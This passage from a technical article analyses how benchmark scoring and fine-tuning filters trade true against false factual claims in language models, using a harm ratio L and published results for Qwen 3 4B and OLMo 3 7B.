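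This rule is stricter than an accuracy target for the whole answer, such as those Gong and colleagues let users set. The first four claims would average 87% accuracy, which meets an 80% target, but including the fourth does more harm than good when L is 4.

### Tests that reward guessing

The same rule appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, L is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

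"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

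Vempala and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because harm depends on the application and its users. They therefore accept somewhat arbitrary targets, as long as the instructions state them. A developer with a particular application in mind can at least estimate the harm.

Their analysis of pre-training also suggests why elaborate answers contain so many claims below the threshold. They expect a base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, to be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong. The citations and dates that make an answer look expert are often facts of this kind.

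Vempala and colleagues' summary for OpenAI shows how much the scoring can matter. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time, and declined the rest. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gives 2 more right answers but 49 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if L is below about 0.04. If L is above about 0.85, declining every question would score higher than using either model.

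Every score or reward implies some value of L, even if nobody chose it deliberately. These values follow from the scoring rules described in earlier sections:

| Score or reward | A claim or answer helps if its chance of being right exceeds | Implied L |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with no credit for "I don't know" | 0% | 0 |
| F1@20, for an answer with 9 of 10 claims supported | 30% | 0.4 |
| KnowRL's reward for short answers | 67% | 2 |
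| FactGRPO's precision term, for an answer with 40 of 50 claims supported | 78% | 3.5 |

Until an answer reaches its target number of supported claims, adding a claim raises its expected F1@K only if the claim's probability of being true is above half the current F1. That threshold can't exceed 50%, so the implied L (the harm of a false claim relative to the benefit of a true one) is never above 1. A developer who thinks a false claim does more harm than a true one does good shouldn't choose between models by F1@K alone.

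The threshold also has to apply to each claim rather than to the whole answer. Vempala and colleagues mostly discuss single questions, and their framework counts a biography with any falsehood as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. A biography with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, has only a 35% chance of being error-free. A model that applied a 75% threshold to the whole biography would decline to write it, even though every claim meets that threshold.

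### Applying the rule to published results

A developer can't simply put a threshold of 0.8 into a training-data filter. The expert's claims are presumably true, so the filter measures what the base model knows, and its effect on the model's later claims is indirect. The practical approach is to train models with different filters, count their supported and unsupported claims, and calculate

net value = supported claims − L × unsupported claims

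Becker and colleagues published enough figures to do this for Qwen 3 4B. The unsupported counts below are approximate because they are calculated from support rates:

| | Ordinary SFT | UNIT-cut | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: supported claims | 5,061 | 5,043 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: unsupported claims | 9,000 | 6,140 | 2,000 |
| WildHalu: supported claims | 8,059 | 8,111 | 6,157 |
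| WildHalu: unsupported claims | 2,460 | 1,880 | 1,160 |

Recall Rewrite removes claims the base model can't consistently recall. On biographies, it loses about 2,500 supported claims and avoids about 7,000 unsupported ones, so it beats ordinary SFT if L, the harm of an unsupported claim relative to the value of a supported one, is above about 0.36. On WildHalu, it loses about 1,900 supported claims and avoids 1,300 unsupported ones, so the break-even is about 1.5. The break-even is higher there because the model has learned more about the subjects, so more of the lost claims would have been true (59%, compared with 26% on biographies). OLMo 3 7B shows the same pattern, with break-evens of about 0.33 on biographies and 1.35 on WildHalu.

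Recall Rewrite should be compared with UNIT-cut rather than ordinary SFT, because UNIT-cut beats ordinary SFT at almost any value of L. UNIT-cut keeps nearly all the supported claims on both benchmarks and avoids about 2,900 unsupported ones on biographies and 600 on WildHalu. Against UNIT-cut, Recall Rewrite's break-even value of L rises to about 0.6 on biographies and 2.7 on WildHalu.

The net values show which method is best at each cost:

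| L | Biographies: SFT | UNIT-cut | Recall Rewrite | WildHalu: SFT | UNIT-cut | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 2,100 | 7,400 | 7,600 | 5,900 |
| 1 | −3,900 | −1,100 | 600 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 5,000 |
| 2 | −12,900 | −7,200 | −1,400 | 3,100 | 4,400 | 3,800 |
| 4 | −30,900 | −19,500 | −5,400 | −1,800 | 600 | 1,500 |

With L at 4, Recall Rewrite is the best of the three methods on biographies, but its net value is still negative. A model that refused every biography would do better. All three methods have negative net value once L is above about 1.3, so none of them would make this model suitable for careful biographical work from memory. The developer would need retrieval or a stronger model.

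An existing chat model may also be better than anything the developer trains. Alibaba's official chat version of Qwen 3 4B made about 6,100 supported and 4,000 unsupported claims in biographies, and about 8,700 supported and 1,400 unsupported claims on WildHalu. It did better than UNIT-cut on all four counts. The comparison isn't controlled, because Alibaba used far more data and more training stages, and that data may have included the benchmark material. But a developer choosing a model still needs to know which one performs better.

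More SFT data isn't an obvious remedy. When Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on Tülu 3, a much larger general dataset, the support rate on biographies was 34.4%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary SFT on their small dataset, and the number of supported claims fell to 2,689.

The same calculation can help a developer decide how strict a filter should be. Wu and colleagues chose UNIT-cut's 25% cut-off for simplicity and note that other values would make the method more or less conservative. When Becker and colleagues held the number of training refusals at 100, switching from the lenient filter to the strict one reduced the number of supported claims in biographies by about 1,070 and the number of unsupported ones by about 2,200. The stricter filter was therefore worthwhile if L was above about 0.5.

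### What the calculation leaves out

Counting every true claim as worth 1 ignores relevance. If half the supported claims that Recall Rewrite loses on WildHalu were of no use to readers, its break-even against UNIT-cut would fall from 2.7 to about 1.35.

A single L also treats all errors as equally harmful. OpenAI's accuracy guide contrasts bad copy that a person has to fix with a mistaken refund of $1,000 instead of $100. In the pharmacists' answers, a wrong approval date might do about as much harm as a right one does good, which gives a threshold of 50%. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%. The hospital would do better to count the two kinds of claim separately and take doses from a checked document.

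Refusals count as zero in this calculation, but an honest refusal can save the reader time or send them to a better source. Recall Rewrite refused 248 more biographies than ordinary SFT. If each extra refusal were worth three true claims, the break-even would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. If each were worth more than about ten, Recall Rewrite would score higher even with no penalty for errors. A needless refusal could have negative value, though.

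The checker's mistakes could also change the results. If a tenth of the unsupported claims that Recall Rewrite avoided in biographies were true, the break-even against ordinary SFT would rise from 0.36 to about 0.5. The counts also exclude claims the checker labelled "Not known", which could favour either method. A developer whose estimate of L is close to a break-even should treat the two methods as tied and choose the cheaper one.

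### A short procedure

1. **Set L before looking at any scores.** Ask the people who will deal with the errors how many correct details they would give up to avoid one wrong one. Do this separately for the most dangerous kinds of claim.
2. **Test the untuned model.** Give an existing chat model a good prompt and, if facts matter, the relevant documents. OpenAI suggests starting with at least 20 questions with known answers. That is enough to reveal the main failures, but comparing support rates takes many more.
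3. **Probe the base model on a sample of claims.** Take about 200 claims from as many different expert answers as possible, and ask several differently worded questions about each. If the model knows about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points. A high share doesn't make filtering pointless, since UNIT-cut helped Qwen 3 4B even though that model already knew most of the claims.
4. **Look at what the model doesn't know.** If users need those details, supply them through retrieval and put the documents in the training prompts. If they don't, remove them.
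5. **Train on both the original and the filtered answers.** Use the same prompts and settings, and try more than one filter strength if the budget allows.
6. **Report the support rate, the supported-claim count and the refusals together.** Include the untuned model, use the same questions for every model, and have a specialist check a sample of accepted claims, rejected claims and refusals. Then calculate the net value at the chosen L, and at half and double that value. If the best model changes within that range, the estimate of L needs more work before the developer chooses a model.
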